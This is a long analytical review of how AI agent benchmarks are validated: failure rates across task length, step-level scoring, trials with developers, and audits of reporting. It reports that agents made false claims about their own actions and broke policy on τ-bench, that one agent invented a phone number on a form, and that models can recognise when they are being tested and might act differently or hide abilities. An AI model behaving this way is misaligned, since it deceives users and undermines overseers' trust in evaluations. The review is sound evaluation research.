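In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which have a shape parameter k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

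Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that plotting success rate against task length cannot support the conclusion that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 5% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Agents would pass 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 57.6% of two-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate would appear to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to about 20% in the second and about 8% by the fifth. It is constant within every task, but appears to fall because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

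Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. If S(t) is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length t, Zhao's model gives

P(two runs both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the multiplier is 2. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour of a long run would carry less risk than the first hour of a new run. Two one-hour runs would then carry the same total risk as a single run longer than two hours, so the multiplier would be above 2.

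Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. Results from the newer release were less clear. They suggested a rising hazard for three of the five strong models with enough data when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

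These results depend on strong assumptions in a single-author preprint. The most important is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that carries on for another hour. If tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, the data would look the same as if the hazard rose during each task. METR's data do not contain the same task at several lengths, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

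Sinha and colleagues varied the length of one task. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

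To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history. The models were apparently imitating their own mistakes. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

The experiment tested 2025 models on adding numbers, which is very different from maintaining software. But because it changed the history and measured the effect, it is better evidence of dependence between steps than any curve fitted to finished runs. It also suggests that the dependence differs between kinds of model, so a correction estimated on one kind might be wrong for another.

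### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to keep one score per run, as is usual, because the steps can then depend on one another in any way. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), for example, fits a Rasch model to one result per task and uses the trajectories of earlier agents only as extra information during training. However, a run of a thousand steps then yields a single pass or fail, which doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

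A second option comes from reading tests, where several questions about one passage tend to stand or fall together. Howard Wainer and Gerald Kiely called such a group a testlet in 1987. Later models gave each test-taker a separate adjustment γ for each testlet:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + γ − b)))

Evaluators could treat an agent's run as a testlet whose items are milestones that apply to every run, such as finding the right booking or refusing a forbidden change. They can check how strongly the items depend on one another. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for several criteria applied to the same run by comparing the criteria's Q3 values with values from simulated data in which the criteria are independent.

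Treating the milestones in a run as a testlet avoids overstating the evidence they provide. If ten milestones have a correlation of 0.5 with one another after allowing for ability, their average is only as precise as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent results. The adjustment is still too simple for agents, because γ affects every item in the run equally. An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong booking, can spoil every later step, while a mistake in the last message doesn't affect the steps before it.

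Evaluators could instead model each step given the state that the agent faces. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a step in this direction with a hazard model for episodes of up to 20 steps:

ln(h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + x_i · β

Here h_i(t) is the chance that agent i ends the episode at step t, given that it hasn't already. The term α_t lets this chance differ from step to step, and x_i describes the experimental conditions. A fuller model would add the state of the environment, but agents rarely reach the same state twice, so researchers would have to decide which states count as similar.

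Scoring each step given the current state can also leave out the agent's role in causing that state. An agent that deletes half of an airline's bookings and then repairs the damage well would score highly on the later steps. Those scores may be a fair measure of skill at repairing damage, but the airline would not want them included in a customer service score.

The last remedy is to save the environment at chosen points and start every agent from the same checkpoints. Each step then becomes much like an ordinary test item, and evaluators can see how an agent handles a refund even if it would never have reached one. Zhao recommends a version that runs the same task at several lengths, repeats each run, and plants errors in some of them. But like the software company's test on restored code, this design removes the consequences of the agent's own earlier choices.

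One score per run is the safest basis for a claim about completing whole jobs, since it needs the fewest assumptions. Checkpoints are better for finding which part of a job an agent cannot do.

### Agent studies that scored the steps

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five language models on 200 tasks. The experts marked a step +1 if it helped, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

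The labels are consistent partly because of a rule that makes them depend on one another. After an error, annotators also gave −1 to every later step that relied on it, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. Suppose two agents fail a task because each makes the same mistake after two good steps. One stops there, so 67% of its steps are correct. The other takes seven more steps that build on the mistake, so only 20% of its steps are correct.

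Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Ranking models by average step score would therefore reward quitting. Fan and colleagues also look for the first error in each run, which avoids this problem but does not measure whether the agent recovers. First errors often came at the first step in the question-answering benchmarks and later in customer service, so a single failure rate would not describe both.

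Fan and colleagues then tested whether step scores help to choose the best of eight runs on GAIA. Choosing by predicted outcome and then by step scores beat choosing by predicted outcome alone with each of the five language models they tried, by 1.9 to 15 percentage points. All the percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were 53 tasks and that the gains were between one and eight tasks.

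When the researchers judged each step without carrying errors forward, the success rate rose by about 4 points for one model and fell by 6 and 13 points for two others, so the usefulness of step scores depended on the scoring rule. The outcome scores in this comparison were a language model's guesses about which runs had succeeded. The result therefore shows that step scores can improve such guesses, but not that they add anything once the evaluator knows the outcome.

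In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used the steps in each run to decide which successes should count. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each τ-bench airline and retail task. A passing run still counted only if the agent also met six conditions, including obeying the company's policy, describing it correctly, reporting data accurately, and having done what it told the customer it had done.

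Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs broke at least one condition. On the retail tasks, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead. GPT-5 kept its lead, but its pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%.

This method gives each run one score based on whether a violation occurred anywhere in it, so it avoids the problem of adding up dependent steps. It also treats all violations alike, so misquoting a rule disqualifies a run just as issuing a forbidden refund does. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94%. That check covered only flagged runs, so it does not show how many violations the judge missed.

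Rezaeian and colleagues needed no judge, because a program can determine whether a tool call is valid. They tested three language models with four ways of organising the agent's work. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting. Prompt planning writes a plan first but does not enforce it, while plan-conditioned ReAct gives the agent the plan to follow. Dual-loop checks the plan for errors before the agent follows it. These are the results for two of the models on BFCL:

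| Method | GPT-5.4: all calls valid | GPT-5.4: task success | Llama 4 Maverick: all calls valid | Llama 4 Maverick: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69% | 61% | 37% | 27% |
| Prompt planning | 78% | 78% | 60% | 56% |
| Plan-conditioned ReAct | 47% | 94% | 5% | 74% |
| Dual-loop | 94% | 94% | 88% | 79% |

GPT-5.4 made far more invalid calls when following an unchecked plan than with plain ReAct, but it also succeeded far more often. An evaluator who knew only how often each agent made invalid calls would have expected plain ReAct to do better. After making an invalid call, the agent recovered in 88% of runs when following a plan and in none of 61 runs with plain ReAct.

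The advantage of checking plans did not carry over to airline and retail tasks from a later version of τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the study could not measure how much step scores vary between runs.

An invalid call is not always a fault. In one example, an agent tried to delete a contact without the required identifier, got an error message, looked up the identifier and tried again. This may be a sensible way to work if a failed call does no harm, but it would be a poor way to handle payments. Whether the invalid call should lower the score depends on the construct being measured, so a record of valid and invalid calls is not enough to decide.

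### What human testing offers

Educational testers met this problem decades ago, when computers allowed them to record how people solved a problem as well as their answers. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond set out a general method, evidence-centred design, in *On the Structure of Educational Assessments* (2003). Test designers specify three things before they build the test:

- The *student model* states which skills the test is meant to measure.
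- The *evidence model* states which features of a person's work reveal those skills, how to score them, and how the scores combine.
- The *task model* describes situations that will bring out those features.

In this approach, a click or a tool call counts as evidence only once the designer has given a reason for treating it that way. Mislevy had earlier worked on HYDRIVE, a computer system that trained US Air Force technicians to find faults in aircraft hydraulics. It scored each action according to which faults were still possible at that point, so a check that was informative early on could be redundant later. Conditioning scores on the state in this way was feasible because the designers knew the hydraulic system in detail.

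From the 1960s, American medical examinations used paper cases in which candidates chose questions, tests and treatments and uncovered the result of each choice. The step-by-step scoring rewarded thoroughness, so experienced doctors who went quickly to the right diagnosis sometimes scored lower than less experienced ones. An agent benchmark that awards points for each expected step could penalise expert agents in the same way.

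The US medical licensing examination introduced computer-based cases in 1999. The candidate orders tests and treatments and moves a clock forward, and the simulated patient improves or deteriorates. To develop the scoring, researchers had doctors rate a sample of complete records, then used regression to predict those ratings from the helpful and harmful actions in each record and their timing. The actions in a case all contribute to one score instead of being treated as separate items, and candidates complete about a dozen cases.

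The 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, included a question in which students had to work out how three unlabelled controls affected a room's temperature and humidity. Samuel Greiff, Sascha Wüstenberg and Francesco Avvisati later analysed the computer logs. Students who changed one control at a time did better on this question, as expected, since the strategy helps to solve it. They also did better on the rest of the problem-solving test, which is stronger evidence that the strategy reflects a general skill. The next question showed students the correct answer to the first before asking them to reach a target temperature. This served as a fixed checkpoint, so students who had failed the first question could still attempt the second.

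Much of this carries over to agents, especially justifying each process score in advance and combining the scores within a case. The calibration is harder to copy because agent studies often include few systems. A process feature may also mean something different in a language model, which might work out what a control does in its private reasoning, without using it. Unlike medical examiners, however, evaluators can restart an agent from an identical state a hundred times.

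Yu Lu Liu and colleagues adapted evidence-centred design to language model benchmarks in *ECBD* (2024). Its five modules cover the capability, the content of the test, how the model is adapted to take it, the assembly of items, and the evidence drawn from responses. Developers have to describe and justify their choices in each module. Liu and colleagues used the framework to analyse BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, none of which was built for agents that change their environment. For an agent benchmark, the adaptation module could cover the scaffold, and developers would naturally use the evidence module to state what a step counts for and why. The framework would expose a missing justification, but it does not supply a statistical model for dependent steps.

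### The result that would settle the matter

If following the rules is part of the construct, as it is for an airline agent, evaluators have to look at the steps and need no further evidence to justify doing so. It is still unclear whether step scores better support claims about something else, such as how well an agent will do its job next month.

None of these agent studies compared step scores with a criterion outside the test. A decisive study would run many agents on the same tasks, score the steps by a rule fixed in advance, and later measure something that matters, such as the share of each agent's work that engineers accept. The evaluators would then fit

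criterion = a + b × outcome score + c × step score + error

and test the equation on agents left out of the fit. Each agent would need enough runs to make its pass rate nearly free of chance variation. Otherwise the step score might help only because the pass rate was noisy, and evaluators could get the same benefit by paying for more runs.

If c were clearly different from zero and the predictions for new agents improved, step scores would add validity for that claim. If c were close to zero with a narrow interval, evaluators could still use steps to find faults but would have no reason to include them in the score. Evaluators would need about 48 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (a correlation of 0.4 after accounting for outcomes). Fan and colleagues used five language models, and Cao and colleagues used three.

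## Whether agent scores predict performance outside the test

Any claim that a test score predicts how an agent will do at work needs a criterion, just as the equation for step scores does. Some researchers think evaluators should look for scores that predict performance at work before anything else. With reliable predictions, the airline could choose an agent even while researchers disagreed about whether customer service ability is one skill or several.

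### The case for putting prediction first

Burden takes this position. One advantage of prediction is that it tests the whole pipeline at once. A wrong answer key, an unrealistic simulated user and an unsuitable scaffold can all weaken the link between score and outcome. An evaluator who measures that link learns their combined effect without having to assume, as Caban's product rule does, how the faults interact.

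A strong correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness at work can be misleading, because newer models tend to do better on both. Across several years of models, almost any benchmark would correlate with usefulness, and so would release date. A benchmark is informative only if it predicts usefulness better than release date does, or distinguishes more useful agents from less useful ones released at about the same time.

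Companies rarely deploy agents that scored badly, so they see outcomes only for agents with similar scores. This distorts the correlation in the other direction. Suppose scores and outcomes have a correlation of 0.60 among all agents. If the scores of the deployed agents vary only half as much, the correlation among those agents is about 0.35 by the standard formula. A company could wrongly conclude from its own records that the test was nearly useless.

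### A proposal to reward rankings that transfer

Leaderboards usually rank agents by their average score. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want them to take account of how well a ranking on one set of tasks forecasts the ranking on another. They work with AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents help to run and maintain industrial equipment, and they propose three tests:

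- *Held-out scenarios*: rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and compare that with their ranking on the rest. Passing this test means little, but failing it would be damning.
- *A different subset*: rank the agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets, such as chillers and compressors, and compare that with their ranking on the sixth.
- *Altered wording*: rephrase the requests, rename the equipment, describe the dates differently or add irrelevant details, all without changing the underlying task.

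They also sketch a score for each configuration c, meaning a model with a particular scaffold and settings:

PV(c) = α × mean score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores

The variation in rank is the standard deviation of the configuration's rank across the three tests, and the spread is the interquartile range of its scores on individual scenarios. Patel and colleagues have not settled the form of the equation or the weights α, β and γ, which researchers would have to estimate. The spread term would behave oddly with pass-or-fail grading, because an agent that passes 70% of its scenarios has an interquartile range of 1, while agents that pass 80% and 20% both have a range of 0.

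The main evidence comes from a competition on AssetOpsBench with 149 teams. On the planning track, the public rankings of 20 of the teams had a correlation of 0.69 with their rankings on hidden tasks. On the execution track, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. The execution result is compatible with no relation or a moderate one in either direction, and Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. They concede that the evidence overall is too thin to confirm their position.

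Some of their other evidence concerns scores rather than rankings. On a related benchmark for predicting equipment failures, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. If every agent scored lower on motors by the same amount, their ranking would not change. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) likewise reports that, across eight agent benchmarks, changes in the evaluation protocol worsened predictions of agents' rankings much less than predictions of their absolute scores.

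All three proposed tests compare one part of a benchmark with another. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to results in use, such as how often operators override an agent. Hardy and colleagues' comparison with four outside benchmarks has the same limitation, because those benchmarks are also tests.

### How noise limits a correlation

Even a test of exactly the right skill will predict poorly if its scores are noisy. Write the observed score as X = T + E, where T is what the score would be without measurement error and E is the error. Write the observed outcome in the same way as Y = U + F. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they add nothing to the covariance between X and Y, but they increase both variances. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the errors shrink it:

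r(X, Y) = r(T, U) × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y)

Here ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities of the score and the outcome. Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation.

With the reliability of 0.148 that Hardy and colleagues estimated for ranking models on Online-Mind2Web, the observed correlation can reach only √0.148, or about 0.38, even if the true correlation is 1 and the outcome has no measurement error. A noisier outcome lowers the limit further, while a claim about whole systems has a much higher one:

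| What the score ranks | Reliability of the score | Reliability of the outcome | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.148 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Models | 0.148 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Systems | 0.974 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Systems | 0.974 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The limit for models is uncertain. The closely related estimate of agreement between scaffolds had an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, and reliabilities in that range would put the limit between 0.06 and 0.76. The limit also holds only if errors in the test are unrelated to errors at work. If a company deployed models in the benchmark's scaffold, its results would include the same scaffold effects, so the figures for systems would suit it better.

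Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from a noisy one. This is risky with few agents. An observed correlation of 0.30, with reliabilities of 0.148 and 0.50, would imply a true correlation of 1.10, which is impossible. Either at least one of the three estimates would have to be wrong, or the measurement errors would have to be correlated.

Attenuation is also a problem for the proposal to reward rankings that transfer. One of the four conditions Patel and colleagues set for accepting their position is that the correlation between in-sample and out-of-sample rankings falls below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. Noise alone could meet that condition, because two sets of tasks with reliabilities of 0.80 cannot be expected to correlate above 0.80, even if they measure the same ability. In the planning competition, the 20 teams had only eight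 different public scores, so ties may account for some of the disagreement. Researchers would have to estimate the reliability of both rankings before they could attribute a low correlation to a change of setting.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

The software company wanted to know whether engineers would accept an agent's changes. METR (2026) came close to measuring this for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's open-source projects and had them review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or request changes.

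Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would count as 50%. Without this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below their automated test scores. With it, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

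Dividing by 0.68 corrects for maintainers rejecting good patches, but it assumes they never accept bad ones. If they sometimes do, the models' true results are lower than METR's figures. The true results may instead be higher, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for one issue. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI's audits also found overly strict tests, which is another reason to doubt the assumption.

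METR's results show that a score of 60% on this benchmark is not a reason to expect maintainers to merge 60% of an agent's patches. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review.

The benchmark failed to predict the level of success, but it could still rank agents correctly. Results from both graders improved with newer models. However, METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than the Anthropic models' code, even though GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the automated tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60. Five models are too few for a useful estimate of how well the benchmark predicts the maintainers' ranking.

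### Trials with working developers

A merged patch is only part of what an employer wants. METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools save developers time, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

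The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR later noted that the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. People who relied on those scores would probably have expected AI to save time.

The trial measured how quickly people worked with AI, mainly with one code editor and two Claude models, whereas the benchmark measures what an agent does alone. The trial therefore does not show that the benchmark ranked agents wrongly. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues use it to illustrate a more general warning that results about an agent's capability may not carry over to its use by people or to its effects on institutions.

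METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

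Other trials have had different results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that AI features significantly shortened the time that 96 Google engineers spent on a complex task. They warned that the size of the effect might not hold for other tools or later dates. The two organisations' trials differed in developers, tasks and software, so both results could be correct.

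### What randomisation establishes

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who or what gets the AI tools, so large differences between the two groups are unlikely to have another cause, and researchers can attribute an average effect to the tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) separates this *internal validity* from four other requirements. The outcome must reflect what the researchers care about, the result must hold for the people and settings in the claim, the statistics must be strong enough, and other researchers must be able to check the work.

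The guidelines include a template for stating a claim's population, tools, comparison, effect size and period. In that template, METR's first result would be roughly that, between February and June 2025, permission to use early-2025 AI tools increased completion time by 19% (2% to 39%), compared with no AI, for 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well. A claim about junior developers or current agents would need more evidence.

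Under the guidelines, researchers also need a p-value below 0.005 to make a new causal claim. METR's well-known result does not meet this threshold, because its interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. The threshold is strict, and the guidelines do not yet provide evidence that following them improves studies.

A trial also does not show how often the tools help. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and calculated that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The average slowdown could come from small losses on most tasks or large losses on a few.

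The average effect of AI on task time depends on the formula used. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to two hours and shortens a ten-hour task to seven. Total time falls 18%, from 11 hours to 9. But the geometric mean of the two time ratios, which gives both tasks equal weight, corresponds to an 18% slowdown. In METR's data, Lijo found a slowdown of 19% with one summary measure and 24% with another.

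Time is also an incomplete criterion if AI changes the number of mistakes. Lijo suggests calculating the cost of a mistake at which the tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra mistakes per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra mistakes per 100 tasks. A company would lose time by using it if each extra mistake took more than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03) to fix.

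### What open-ended trials add

Some evaluators give an agent one long real-world task and study the run closely. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on developing the app and almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

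According to the log, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A test of coding skill would not have included that form, so it would have missed this behaviour. Open-ended trials are therefore good for finding parts of a job that a benchmark's designers left out. They can also show that a benchmark underestimates an agent, because a person can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

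A single trial is a poor measure of how often an agent succeeds. With 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues say single trials cannot cleanly rank agents, because chance differences between runs may be larger than differences between the agents.

An overlapping group applied the method to research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their papers received 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

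The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in depth. But they also knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same weaknesses, including poor judgement about what was publishable and a failure to abandon weak ideas. This is reasonable evidence that success at research engineering did not extend to whole research projects in these cases. Finding out whether agents with higher benchmark scores write better papers would require many more agents and questions.

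### Agents that recognise a test

Using a test score to predict how an agent will perform in real use assumes that the agent behaves the same way in both settings. An agent that recognises a test might behave differently, for example by following rules more carefully because it expects someone to check, or by hiding an ability that it would use elsewhere.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Both models and people found tests easier to recognise when the records came from agents. The researchers questioned 2025 models directly, so the results show that those models could tell the difference but not whether they acted on it.

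More tasks and repeated runs would not solve this problem, because every run would contain the same cues. The three tests of transfer would not solve it either, since a held-out scenario looks as much like a test as a public one. If recognition improved every agent's behaviour equally, their ranking would stay the same but their absolute scores would be too high. If some agents recognised tests more often than others, the ranking could change as well. Evaluators could compare an agent's behaviour in tests with records of its real work, or give it real jobs that contain no signs of a test.

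### Criteria that are poor, late or missing

Judging a test mainly by how well it predicts requires trusting the criterion, the outcome measure it is meant to predict, and many criteria are poor. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If that means a reliability of about 0.5, even a perfect test of research ability would correlate with the scores at only about 0.71.

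People's self-reports can also be wrong in the same direction, as the developers' were in METR's first trial. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier result.

A criterion can also be reliable and still be the wrong one. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained experts and with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the learning gains, and many agreed less. Choosing models by expert ratings alone would therefore have favoured the wrong ones if the aim was to improve learning.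 These models were not working as agents, but a company that judges agents by reviewers' approval could make the same mistake. Choosing between two criteria requires a view of what matters, so disputes about which construct to measure become disputes about which outcome to predict.

Defenders of prediction can answer part of this objection. Evaluators can measure a criterion's noise, as METR did with the human patches, and allow for it. They can also use several criteria with different weaknesses, such as reviewers' approval and the number of faults found three months later.

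The speed at which agents change is a harder problem. METR's comparison of patches appeared in March 2026, but the newest model it covered dated from September 2025. METR's follow-up trial became less reliable as it ran, because developers grew unwilling to work without AI. A study of old agents would still be useful if the relation between scores and outcomes stayed the same for new ones, but METR's data weakly suggest that it may not. Automated test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR used only models that had been the best at their release.

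For rare harms, results from deployment may come too late to be useful, because the evaluator would have to wait for the harm to happen. To claim from testing, with 95% confidence, that a harm occurs in fewer than a fraction q of runs, an evaluator needs about 3/q runs without it. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 such runs. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if the agent can recognise a test.

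Evaluators can instead count more common warning signs, such as an agent using access that nobody gave it. A test might predict these signs well without showing that they lead to the rare harm. Until that harm has happened often enough to count, evaluators can connect the signs to it only by explaining how one causes the other. That explanation requires the kind of theory about constructs that putting prediction first was supposed to make less important.

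## How much validity evidence agent evaluations report, and why so little

Evaluators may lack validity evidence because they have no theory of what to collect, or because they don't collect what existing theory requires. Audits of published evaluations help distinguish these explanations, because much of the missing evidence could be collected without new theory.

### What the audits found

Agreement between graders is one of the easiest kinds of evidence to report, and the formulas are decades old. Of the 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 that Caban checked, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. That count is reliable because coders only had to check which coefficient each paper reported. Caban and three language models coded the papers independently, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.834.

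Caban also reports that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, reported one incompletely or had none. This figure is much less reliable, because the coders' agreement was only 0.549 on whether a paper had misused a measure and 0.536 on the type of misuse. Caban recommends a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work. The four coders' individual estimates of the misuse rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

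The count of 26 papers and the 80% figure don't measure how common these problems are in the field. Caban chose papers to fill nine categories, including benchmarks that use agreement measures correctly and benchmarks that use them wrongly, so the selection partly determined the result. Some of the papers are not about agents. Five of the papers reviewed did no rating of their own, so they had no agreement to report. If all five are among the 26, excluding them lowers the share without a coefficient from 47% to 42%.

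*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a better idea of general reporting habits because it sampled papers at random. Of the 320 papers it drew from a pool of 628, 227 used a language model as a judge to compare AI systems. Among the papers eligible for each question, 45.8% reported uncertainty and 19.8% reported replication. This sample was not specific to agents either, so underreporting seems to extend well beyond agent evaluation.

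Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve papers on how fully they described the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. Each item received 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.38 for the eight papers on agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the four on static benchmarks, such as sets of maths or programming questions. None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or gave a permanent identifier for the test environment. Without that identifier, another team might unknowingly rerun the test in a different environment.

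The scaffold item, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, slightly raises the agent average, since the other four items average 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average. The cost scores are also inconsistent. One static benchmark got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported the same kind of information and got zero. Without the scaffold and cost items, the average is 0.48 for agent benchmarks and 0.71 for static ones, so the gap remains. However, these scores come from twelve papers and one auditor, and they measure disclosure, so a paper could score well by fully describing a test that measures the wrong thing.

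The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combined about 102,000 public results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, only some of which test agents. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the documentation fields.

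In a literature review, Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers, including 105 that were mainly about agents' behaviour. Of these, 97 contributed a benchmark or scoring method. None contributed an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence, although 31 other papers in the collection contained one. Assurance cases resemble the arguments that Kane asked test developers to write, and engineers already use them for safety-critical systems. A single reviewer assigned the labels, and the counts measure the amount of research published on each subject, not its quality.

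*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025. It found technical measures such as success rates in 83% of papers, human-centred measures such as trust and usability in 30%, and both in 15%. Only 5% followed performance over time. The 30% figure conflicts with the review's own breakdown, which reports human-centred measures in 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers, because any mix of those two groups would average at least 34%. The broad imbalance is still plausible. It matters for content evidence because a company that claims an agent makes its staff more productive needs to know how staff use the agent as well as how many tasks it passes.

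### Which gaps are gaps in theory

The table compares the five approaches on what an agent evaluation must establish. "Done" means at least one agent study has produced usable evidence on the point. "Attempted" means a study addressed it only in part or with thin data. "Absent" means the approach's main agent studies leave it out. Prediction means forecasting an outcome outside any test. Each cell cites the work behind the mark.

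| Approach | Meaning of the construct | Object of measurement | Dependent steps | Sound environment and grader | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from score to claim | Attempted: Uuk and colleagues | Attempted: Kirgis and colleagues | Absent: Uuk and colleagues | Done: Kirgis and colleagues | Attempted: Uuk and colleagues |
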